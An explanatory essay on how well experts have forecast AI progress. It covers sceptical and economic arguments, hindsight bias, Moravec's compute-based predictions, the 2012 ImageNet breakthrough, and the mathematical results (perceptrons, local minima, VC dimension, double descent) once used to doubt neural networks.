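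In his most recent statement about dates, from early 2026, he said society should work much harder on AI safety because "Even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot." He offers this as a possibility, not a forecast, but it would put general AI between 2036 and 2046. Researchers surveyed as recently as 2022 gave even odds of general AI only by 2059. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, but a position that counts as sceptical in 2026 would have sounded bold a few years earlier. Newman made the same observation in 2023 about his own estimate of "decades".

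In a 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student who had been learning to program for a month. That was true then, though software has since passed this test, and he offered it as a reason to think that AI capable of improving AI was a long way off. His doubts about robots doing physical work have held up better. He called it "ludicrous" to claim that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 in ten to twenty years, and pointed out that no robots were doing the job. The earliest deadline for that claim is 2027, and there is little sign that it will be met. In September 2025 he argued that humanoid robots trained on video would not learn to use their hands well, because video carries no information about touch.

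Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to explain why the field keeps making such mistakes in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She described four fallacies:

- People assume that success on a narrow task is a first step along a continuous road to general intelligence.
- They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
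- They give programs and benchmarks names such as "reading comprehension" and then take the names literally.
- They assume that intelligence resides in the brain alone and does not depend on having a body.

Mitchell set no dates, so her essay cannot be right or wrong in the way a forecast can. The second fallacy fits later events rather well, since AI could solve olympiad mathematics problems before it could do housework. (Not every sceptic likes this idea. A January 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list among their work in *At a glance* calls the usual version "neither true nor useful".) Her case for the first fallacy looks weaker than it did. In 2021 a program that succeeded at one task could usually do nothing else, but in 2026 a single model can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

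The economist Daron Acemoglu made a newer form of the argument in October 2026. He wrote that there is "no doubt that current AI models have impressive capabilities", but he holds that intelligence is general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings, and that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead. Gans (2026) reprinted the remark with his own reply in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

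Acemoglu and Marcus may be right about all this, but that would not excuse the forecasts. The superforecasters who underestimated progress on MATH were predicting a score, and they were wrong about it whether or not the program that achieved it was intelligent. The argument applies only to forecasts of general intelligence itself, and even there it could become impossible to disprove. Newman defends redefining intelligence each time a machine passes a test, because passing often shows that the test was easier than anyone thought. Chess, for example, turned out to need search rather than general thought. That is a fair point about chess, but someone can say the same after every success unless they have named the decisive test in advance.

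### A slow effect on the world

People who make the economic argument concede most of what the other side says about AI's abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change before anyone gets the full benefit. Each step has its own limits on speed, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) therefore told readers who had come to agree with them after a disappointing model that they had misunderstood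 their view. They expect effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

Software has been the hardest test of this claim. Narayanan said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that by mid-2026 AI was writing most code, but the number of employed software engineers was still growing. He divides the work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the code and being accountable for it. If AI made writing the code instant, the other two thirds of the work would remain, and an engineer could finish one and a half times as much as before. He thinks the other two parts have in practice expanded to fill the time saved.

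The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to whole countries. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so even if AI doubled productivity in all of them, total output would rise by only 20%. The article uses this to argue against Dario Amodei's prediction of 10 to 15% growth a year. But even the article's pessimistic estimate, spread over ten years, would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the current American rate of about 2%.

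So far AI has had little visible effect on American economic statistics. Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5% in May 2026. In July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The economist Luis Garicano said in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody could still doubt AI's importance after the models of early 2026, but he could find no collapse in work for translators, customer-service agents or programmers. Some researchers have found that job postings fell further in the occupations most exposed to AI. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites work showing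 that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT, and fits the rise in interest rates better.

The political commentator Richard Hanania wrote in November 2026 that those who predicted AI would get much better very fast "have clearly been correct", and that there is a long record of AI doing things soon after people said it never would. He found the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result, asking "Where is the growth? The job loss?"

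Hanania's version of this argument is the most defensible, but it concedes that there was a failure. He grants that people who doubted the technology were wrong, and says that those who expected upheaval have also been wrong so far. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was "eerily accurate" about the technology, but that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, as he has acknowledged.

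Their own record is also uneven. The slow economic effect they predicted has roughly held for the nineteen months since the essay appeared. But their June 2024 essay on "scaling myths" had the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when," and scaling had not run out two years later. In September 2025 they noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after the first release. Adoption has since grown faster than expected. OpenAI's business customers have rapidly increased their use of its most capable models, and AI's share of work and the AI companies' revenue have both exceeded most forecasts.

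Other critics dispute the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a transformation can be slow and still be "categorically different" from earlier ones. It also criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for measuring adoption with surveys of adults, which leave out businesses that connect to the models directly. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan's comments as describing a steady path to something very like general AI within a few decades, and argues that it is strange to call this normal. These objections show that a person can accept the whole theory of slow adoption and still think that most experts badly underestimated the technology, though neither shows that the economic effect will come soon.

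### The part played by hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and telling some of them how it had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than those who did not, even when told to answer as if they didn't know. He and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later recalled their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to outcomes they believed had happened.

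This suggests that the rise of language models looks inevitable now but did not in 2018. Selective memory adds to this distortion. People joke for years about a confident "AI will never do this" after AI does it, but they rarely repeat a cautious forecast that came true.

This is a strong objection to any argument built from quotations, including the argument that people over-predicted progress. People remember Simon, Minsky and Hinton on radiologists for the same reason. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan, recalls somebody now famous in Silicon Valley pointing at a field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. That story doesn't show how common such predictions were. The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast should be treated with the same caution, since among many forecasters somebody was likely to get the technology right.

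The objection is much weaker against forecasts that people wrote down in advance and researchers later scored as a set. The superforecasters who all but ruled out olympiad gold by 2025 did so before the event, so their error cannot be a product of faulty memory. Nor did anyone choose the question because they had got it wrong. Some selection remains possible, because the people who write tournament questions may favour subjects in which AI is moving quickly. But hindsight mainly distorts the judgement that forecasters should have known better, which depends on what evidence they had at the time.

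### What would count as a failure

The obvious test of an argument based on past over-prediction is whether, in a collection of forecasts fixed in advance, most errors underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasts for language, mathematics and programming already show this pattern. Forecasts of general intelligence can't be checked yet, because their dates have not arrived.

By his own account, Marcus would have been wrong if language models became reliable at everything on his list by the summer of 2028 without some new way of representing the world. The AI researcher François Chollet has given a simpler test. He says there is "zero job from 2022" that AI can perform from end to end without supervision, and he names translation and customer support as jobs one might have expected AI to take over first.

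The economists have made a measurable prediction, though it will take longer to check. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones accepts very rapid progress in AI's abilities and still expects only modest extra growth in the medium term. A sustained acceleration in the early 2030s would count against his forecast. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the United States Congress, has moved slightly in the other direction. In February 2026 it assumed for the first time that AI would raise future output per worker. If the recent rise in productivity proves temporary, the error could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over a decade, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

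Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that would count against their view if they proved false. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They say the parts of their view are so closely connected that if it is wrong, it is probably wrong "wholesale". A footnote adds that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which they thought in September 2025 was nowhere close. A year later, METR estimated how much Anthropic's own AI had sped up the company's progress. That estimate is evidence against their judgement about recursive self-improvement, although outsiders cannot yet check it.

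## Whether the evidence existed in time

Forecasters deserve blame only for ignoring evidence they could have had. Some people think AI researchers had almost no such evidence until about 2012. Neural networks needed far more computing power than a laboratory could afford, and other methods worked better on the machines researchers had. But a few people predicted something like today's AI long before then, so either they had evidence that their colleagues overlooked or they were lucky.

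### How weak computers hide the better method

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his 2019 newsletter, Gwern asked why he and nearly everyone else had been wrong to ignore connectionism. He is usually willing to believe a graph of a trend, but he couldn't remember seeing one for neural networks. He wondered "what graph should I have believed, or if it didn't exist, why not?"

Gwern argues that a researcher with little compute and little data can always get a better result by building in what people already know about the problem, which he calls the "sweet shortcut". A general learning method has to discover everything from data, so it does worst under these conditions, and money and students go elsewhere. With hardly anyone working on it, nobody finds the many small techniques it needs, and it goes on looking useless. Cheaper computers don't help for a long time, because nobody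 takes seriously a promise that the method will work on machines that don't exist yet. In his account, this ends only when hardware is so cheap that someone with almost no funding can afford to fail repeatedly.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Peter Norvig's account of a visit by Geoffrey Hinton in about 1981, when Norvig, who later co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was a student at Berkeley. Norvig and his friends were so taken with neural networks that they built one from scratch. It learned a toy logic problem and then a slightly harder one. They ran it on a real problem overnight and then for another day, but it never settled on an answer, so they went back to writing knowledge into programs by hand. Gwern estimates that the whole experiment would have taken less than a thousandth of a second on a graphics chip from 2020.

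In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found the same pattern across seventy years of research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and always helps in the short run. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from a rival approach that uses much more computation for search and learning. Sutton thinks people keep making this mistake because they treat the available computing power as fixed, which is nearly true during one project but badly wrong over a career.

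His examples include the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to give programs a human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already beaten programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

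Gwern and Sutton agree about the pattern but disagree about how far it excuses anyone. Gwern thinks the trap was unavoidable. He argues that if someone had invented backpropagation (the procedure that works out how to change each weight) in the 1950s, there would have been no networks worth training with it. Sutton complained in 2019 that the field "still" had not learned its lesson, which implies that it had seen enough evidence by then to learn it. Anyone who had watched the speech competition and the chess match had two warnings before 2000 that methods may rank differently on more powerful computers.

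However, Sutton chose his examples after it was known which methods had succeeded, and he lists no general method that people scaled up without success. The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* mentions a more systematic study, but it was also done in hindsight. It examined twenty years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference and found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles.

Gwern's later writing also weakens his claim that nobody could have escaped. In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he says the world's computing resources and scientific budgets could have produced GPT-3 decades earlier. If so, the obstacle was partly the machines and partly people's judgment that the experiment wasn't worth the money.

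### What a careful researcher could have concluded

An invented example makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose that a hand-built method and a general learner attempt the same task. With x times some baseline amount of compute, their error rates are:

hand-built error = 20% + 10% × x^−0.3

learner's error = 60% × x^−0.1

| Compute (x) | Hand-built method | General learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
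| 10 | 25% | 48% |
| 100 | 23% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 19% |

The learner does worse than the hand-built method in every comparison up to 10,000 times the baseline. It pulls ahead at about 50,000 times and keeps improving, while the hand-built method stays just above 20%.

A researcher with only enough compute for the first three rows should use the hand-built method for any product she has to deliver soon. But she can see that with each tenfold increase in compute, the hand-built method's gains halve, while the learner's error falls by a fifth. If she extends both patterns, she will predict that the learner will overtake the hand-built method.

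But other curves fit the same results. If the learner's error were really 25% + 35% × x^−0.19, it would be about 60% and 48% in the first two rows and 40% in the third, less than two percentage points from the figure in the table. On that curve the error never drops below 25%, so the learner never wins. With ordinary noise in the measurements, she couldn't tell which curve she was on. She could at 1,000 times the baseline, where this curve predicts an error of 34% and the other predicts 30%. With only three rows of results, then, she had no good reason to announce either that learning would win or that it was finished, but she did have a good reason to want the larger experiment.

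For a long time AI researchers could not run that experiment. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, enough to cover the whole table above. But the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about one million instructions per second for those thirty years, a period he calls the big freeze. Early laboratories had some of the largest computers in the world. As funding fell and the number of research groups grew, researchers moved to cheaper machines, which offset all the progress in hardware. Computer chess was an exception because large companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

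According to Gwern, nobody had tried to produce intelligence on a supercomputer, so the lack of results was easy to misread. The owners of supercomputers used them to simulate physics, and would never have let someone tie one up for years to get a neural network working. Gwern was replying to the computer scientist Jim Gray, who joked in 1999 that if raw power were enough, supercomputers should start showing intelligence "any day now". Since they weren't, Gray concluded that something fundamental was missing.

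Real crossing curves eventually appeared in print. Gwern cites language-processing papers from 2001, 2007 and 2017 in which one method overtakes another as the amount of data grows, and researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published an early study of scaling in 2017. So the graph he was looking for existed at least three years before GPT-3, and a partial version existed nearly twenty years before. These papers showed that the method that performs best in a small test can fall behind in a larger one, but none showed that a network trained on text would learn to reason.

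### Three projects that met in 2012

Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition depended on three lines of work that had each met with discouragement.

Fei-Fei Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she built ImageNet. As a doctoral student she had put together 9,000 labelled pictures and noticed that programs did better with larger and more varied collections. When she became a professor at Princeton in 2007, she decided to cover every kind of object people commonly see, about 22,000 categories. A mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." She and her student Jia Deng worked out that labelling the pictures with the help of undergraduates would take more than 18 years. They finished in two years by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website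 for small tasks.

The result was a set of 14 million images, and at first few people cared. A major computer-vision conference in 2009 gave Li a poster but no lecture. She used part of the collection to run a competition to attract interest. Support vector machines, a mathematically elegant alternative to neural networks, won in 2010 and 2011. The second year had fewer entries, and the results barely improved. Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

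The chips came from Nvidia, which made graphics processors for video games. These processors do many simple calculations at once. In 2006 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced CUDA, software that let programmers use them for other work. He was thinking of jobs such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Investors thought he was spending heavily on a tiny market, and by the end of 2008 the share price had dropped 70%. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

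Hinton had believed in neural networks since the 1970s, when they were so unfashionable that he worked at four institutions in ten years. He helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986, and interest revived. His former colleague Yann LeCun built networks that at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, but they did badly on larger and more complicated images, and many researchers lost interest again. In 2009 Hinton's group used Nvidia's chips to train a network for speech recognition and got surprisingly good results. Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, which it refused to give him.

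His students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever used two of the cards to train their ImageNet network. Its design differed little from that of the networks LeCun built in the 1990s. One that he described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while the 2012 network had eight layers and 60 million. Li, who had thought neural networks were obsolete, flew from California to Florence to hear Krizhevsky present the result. Afterwards, LeCun stood up and said, "This is proof."

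This is good evidence for Gwern's view. The idea was decades old, but the thousandfold increase in size was new, and it required both the pictures and the chips. A reader commented under the article that conventional wisdom had been right about each component, because none worked without the others. The timing also fits. Li released her data in 2009, the graphics cards went on sale in 2010 for about $500 each, and someone ran the decisive experiment within about two years of it becoming affordable.

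Gwern's argument applies less after October 2012. Researchers no longer had to take the power of large networks on trust, at least for images, because they had seen a general learning method overtake hand-built ones on a hard problem after decades of doing worse. Language was still an open question.

### Moravec's arithmetic

*The Scaling Hypothesis* names five people who expected the rise of deep learning when almost nobody else did: Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. Moravec's prediction is the oldest, and it is the easiest to check because he published his calculations.

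Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. His robots' vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second. He then plotted how much computing power $1,000 bought in each year since 1900 and extended the curve, which reached the brain's level in the 2020s.

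Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought the timing would depend on price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target for computing power, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person.

His dates had moved a good deal by then. He listed the changes himself in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004):

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Expected arrival |
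|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about 10 years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, in a supercomputer, with spending like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Critics often say that Hans Moravec promised human-level AI by 2010. The wiki page *Hans Moravec* reproduces a summary of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the summary attributes that date to Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. But the book gives 2010 as the year by which a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for human-level AI, with personal computers following by 2030. Readers still disagree about which of these machines he expected to be intelligent. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), Moravec says the 1988 forecast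 was for humanlike performance in personal computers in forty years, meaning 2028. He wrote this twelve years before 2010, so he wasn't reinterpreting a forecast that had already failed.

In the same preface, he again estimated that humanlike competence would take forty years, which moved the date to 2038. So in 1998 he gave different dates for the hardware and the abilities, and people who quote only "the 2020s" make him sound more exact than he was.

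John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's doctoral supervisor, rejected the whole approach. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objects that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He thought the computers of the day could do it if people programmed them well enough. He was surely right that hardware alone does not guarantee human-level intelligence. But his alternative, waiting for a theoretical breakthrough, gave no way to estimate a date, and it has been a much worse guide than Moravec's approach to where progress came from.

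### Better reasons or better luck

Part of Moravec's success does look like luck. His target of 100 trillion operations per second is the speed of a brain at work, and he had no estimate of the total calculation needed to train a network. A machine with that power would have needed about a hundred years to train GPT-3. He did suggest in 1998 that "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful, would do the training and pass on the results. Such a computer could have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks, but it would need about thirty years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. Moravec underestimated both the computation required and how much companies would pay for it, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

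Moravec was also wrong about the method. In a July 2026 interview, he said he had expected advanced AI to consist of separate modules that people would program for particular functions. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), he had not expected neural networks to become good enough to pass for human in conversation so quickly. His 1998 paper did say that learning would matter more as computers improved. Still, Gwern's description of him as a diehard connectionist doesn't fit what he now says. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that when the interviewer asked whether the 1988 forecast still stood, Moravec replied that things were more or less on track.

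His forecasts about robots, his own specialty, mostly failed. *Mind Children* had led him to expect useful household robots by 1998, and there were none. He then predicted multipurpose robots by 2010.

Moravec correctly predicted that progress would speed up, and he had a good reason. Many experienced researchers in 1998 thought that human-level AI was centuries away, because fifty years of work had barely produced the abilities of an insect. Moravec pointed out that for thirty of those years AI programs had run on computers of the same power. The computers had begun to get faster in about 1990, and programs that recognised speech and drove vehicles had followed. Slow progress before 1990 was therefore poor evidence about what would happen next. Any of his colleagues could have checked this argument, which didn't depend on his estimate of the brain's computing power.

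Several others reasoned from the price of computing. In a 1991 Computerworld interview, the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that steadily cheaper electronics would make it practical for machines to handle speech, images and much else. He also guessed that 80 to 90% of the brain is devoted to recognising patterns and acquiring skills, according to TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today*. He later settled on 2029 for human-level AI. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with trends in hardware and expected superhuman AI by about 2033. Gwern reports that Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, forecast in 2009 that exponential growth in computing would drive AI and that general AI would arrive in about 2028.

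These dates are close together, but they do not independently confirm one another because the forecasters all relied on the same trend. If that trend had stopped in 2005, all of them would have been wrong. It is not yet known whether their dates are correct, but so far the forecasters have been right about the direction of progress, and far closer than the researchers who thought general AI was centuries away.

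The larger group also includes people whose predicted dates have passed. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, wrote in the 1960s that a machine far more intelligent than any person would probably exist before 2000. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists him with Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s could be added to that list, though he had made them conditional on enormous spending that never came. By 1998, his estimate of the necessary computing power had risen a hundredfold and his dates had kept moving back. A reader at the time could reasonably have taken his argument about the big freeze seriously and put little weight on his predicted year.

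Schmidhuber, Sutskever and Amodei are on Gwern's list because they expected neural networks to work, not because they predicted a date. Schmidhuber, who had developed networks for processing sequences in the 1990s, held to the idea through years when few others did. Gwern credits him with foreseeing much of what happened but quotes no figure that could be checked against the outcome. In 2018, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published a chart of the compute used in the largest training runs, which was then doubling every 3.4 months. This measured trend was much steeper than the trend in computer prices that Moravec had used.

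Sutskever had the best evidence, because he had helped to build the 2012 network. He later said that the ideas had all existed beforehand, but that researchers had lacked the data, the compute and the "conviction" that combining them would work. Other researchers could read about the 2012 result, but they had not spent months watching a network improve as it grew. That may explain some of the difference in confidence, but the evidence itself was public. OpenAI published GPT-3's results with graphs showing that performance was still improving with scale. Five months later, Gwern could find no comparable model from any other organisation that was more than about a tenth of GPT-3's size.

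## Arguments from mathematics and computing

Researchers who saw neural networks improve with size could still doubt that the improvement would last, because mathematical results suggested it would not. From the 1960s onwards, theorists proved results about what learning machines can represent, how hard they are to train and how many examples they need. Nearly all of these results are correct, but they usually did not justify the predictions that people drew from them about real machines.

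*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) separates three questions that people often confuse: whether a network can represent a solution, whether anyone can find the right weights in a reasonable time, and whether a network that fits its examples will also do well on new ones. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the next, and theorists found grounds for pessimism about all three.

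### What a single layer can compute

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. It has one layer of adjustable weights and outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, is above zero. Novikoff proved in 1962 that if some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every example, Rosenblatt's training rule will find such a setting after a finite number of mistakes.

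In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved how much such a machine can't do. The usual illustration is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, the perceptron has to meet four conditions:

- Neither input is on, so the answer is no: b < 0
- Only the first is on, so the answer is yes: w₁ + b > 0
- Only the second is on, so the answer is yes: w₂ + b > 0
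- Both are on, so the answer is no: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so the total with both inputs on must be above zero, which contradicts the last condition. A perceptron can therefore get at most three of the four cases right.

The book's harder theorems concern pictures. For example, a perceptron can determine whether the number of black dots is odd or even only if at least one of its units is connected to every point in the picture. To determine whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs units connected to more and more points as the picture grows.

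A neural network with an extra layer can compute exclusive or. Unit A switches on when at least one input is on, and unit B when both are. A final unit that subtracts B from A gives the right answer every time. Many readers nonetheless concluded that neural networks were a dead end.

Minsky and Papert knew this. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train hidden units such as A and B, and Novikoff's guarantee doesn't cover them. Minsky and Papert said it was their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", and they invited other researchers to confirm or reject it. Their famous verdict on neural networks was therefore a conjecture, though it appeared alongside proofs. By 1986, researchers were using backpropagation to train networks with hidden layers, and exclusive or was one of the first problems on which its inventors demonstrated it.

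*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) suggests a more generous reading of the book, in which Minsky and Papert may have meant that networks with several layers couldn't handle complicated functions at any practical size. That would have been reasonable to believe, given the computers of 1969, but it is a claim about computing resources, and the theorems don't establish it.

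### The fear of getting stuck

Hidden layers brought a new worry, that training might end in a bad local minimum. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights, and training moves downhill. For some methods, including support vector machines, the landscape is a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. A network with hidden layers has a landscape with many valleys, and a bad local minimum is a valley whose floor is far above the lowest point.

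Theorists had proved that training even a very small neural network can be hard. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with only two hidden units has any setting of its weights that classifies a given set of examples correctly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve an NP-complete problem quickly in every case. Other theorists constructed data for which the number of local minima grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even in a network of one unit.

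These are worst-case results. As Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar point out, they don't imply that every network people want to train is hard to train. Blum and Rivest also fixed the network at a very small size and required a perfect fit. The problem is easier when the network has thousands of spare units.

There is also reason to expect fewer bad valleys in large networks. A flat point in the loss landscape is the bottom of a valley, or a local minimum, only if the loss rises in every direction. If the loss were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, independently of the others, one flat point in four would be a minimum in a network with two weights, and about one in 10³⁰ in a network with a hundred. The directions aren't independent, so this isn't a proof. But in 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued from similar reasoning and from experiments that training a large network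 mostly runs into saddle points, where the loss still falls in some direction. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then measured the loss along a straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained ones, and found that it usually fell the whole way.

Deep networks did have a training problem, which Sepp Hochreiter analysed in 1991. Backpropagation works out how to change an early layer by multiplying the slopes of all the units between that layer and the output. The S-shaped function that most networks then used has a slope of at most a quarter. After ten layers, the correction can shrink to less than a millionth of its size unless large weights make up for it, so the early layers hardly learn. To someone watching the loss, this looks much like a bad local minimum, but it can be remedied. The 2012 ImageNet network used units that replace negative inputs with zero and pass on positive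 ones unchanged, so the slope for positive inputs is one. Better starting weights and connections that skip over layers later made much deeper networks trainable.

### More parameters than examples

Once researchers could get a large network to fit its training examples, classical theory gave them a reason to distrust the fit. A model that is flexible enough can overfit, which means it memorises its examples, including their errors, and then does badly on new ones.

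Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis made the idea exact in 1971. The VC dimension of a class of models, named after them, is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three: they can divide three points (not in a row) into yes and no in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows every division. Exclusive or is one of the divisions that fail. If d is the VC dimension, the number of examples needed to guarantee an error rate within ε of the best model in the class is roughly

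d / ε²

or d / ε if some model in the class is perfect.

The 2012 ImageNet network had about 1.2 million training pictures. If we use its 60 million parameters as a rough figure for its VC dimension and ignore the constants, the formula gives 6 billion as the number of pictures needed for an error rate within ten percentage points of the best possible. That is 5,000 times as many as the network had. Textbooks taught the same lesson with a U-shaped curve, in which, as a model grows, its error on new cases falls while it is too simple for the data, then rises once it is complex enough to fit the noise.

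But the formula gives a number of examples that is enough for any source of data, including sources designed to be as hard to learn from as possible. A network trained on fewer examples has no such guarantee, but it may still do well on photographs, which are far from the worst case.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues used a simple experiment to show how little the classical account explained. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so that nothing in the pictures could help to predict the labels. With the training settings unchanged, the networks still fitted the labels perfectly, and quickly once fitting began. On new pictures they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as guessing. When the team randomized only some of the labels, the error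 on new pictures rose towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks fitted pictures made of random noise even faster than real pictures with random labels. If networks commonly got stuck in bad local minima, these should have done so, because they had no real pattern to guide them.

The experiment also ruled out one defence of the theory, that large networks were in effect simple because something in their design or training kept most of their freedom out of use. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why. If the networks amounted to a simple class of models, their errors on training examples and on new cases would have to be close together. Random labels make the error on new cases high, so the training error would have been high too, but it was almost zero. Zhang's team also switched off regularisation, the general name for techniques that discourage complicated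 solutions. They found that regularisation sometimes improved performance but was "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good results on new cases. The same network can memorise random labels or learn to recognise frogs, so nobody can tell which it will do by counting its parameters.

Two years later, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the textbook curve to larger models. They accepted the U shape for small models, but showed that the error on new cases peaks where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows, often below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent.

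A simple linear model shows how adding weights can help. When the model has exactly as many weights as examples, usually only one setting of the weights fits them all, and with noisy data those weights have to take extreme values. With more weights, many settings fit, and the usual training method, started from zero, finds the one whose weights are smallest overall. Adding weights can never make this smallest solution larger, because the old solution is still available with the new weights set to zero. Smaller weights tend to give a smoother function, which is less likely to make large errors between the examples.

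*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites forerunners of the double descent curve from as early as 1989, the first of them in a physics journal. So evidence against the simple textbook picture was in print more than twenty years before the ImageNet result, though few people in machine learning would have seen it or known that it applied to networks they could not yet build.

Double descent doesn't fully explain why large networks work. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) calls for new textbooks in its subtitle, but it also warns that most of the studies measured only the error on new cases. That error can fall even while a model becomes more sensitive to the particular examples it was trained on, and the classical theory is about that sensitivity. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) cites later work suggesting that the peak may not be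 an inherent feature of deep learning.

Overfitting was never as serious a problem for language models. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, most of which it saw only once, so it had more examples than parameters. Someone who doubted it in 2020 because of overfitting was applying a lesson about small datasets to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

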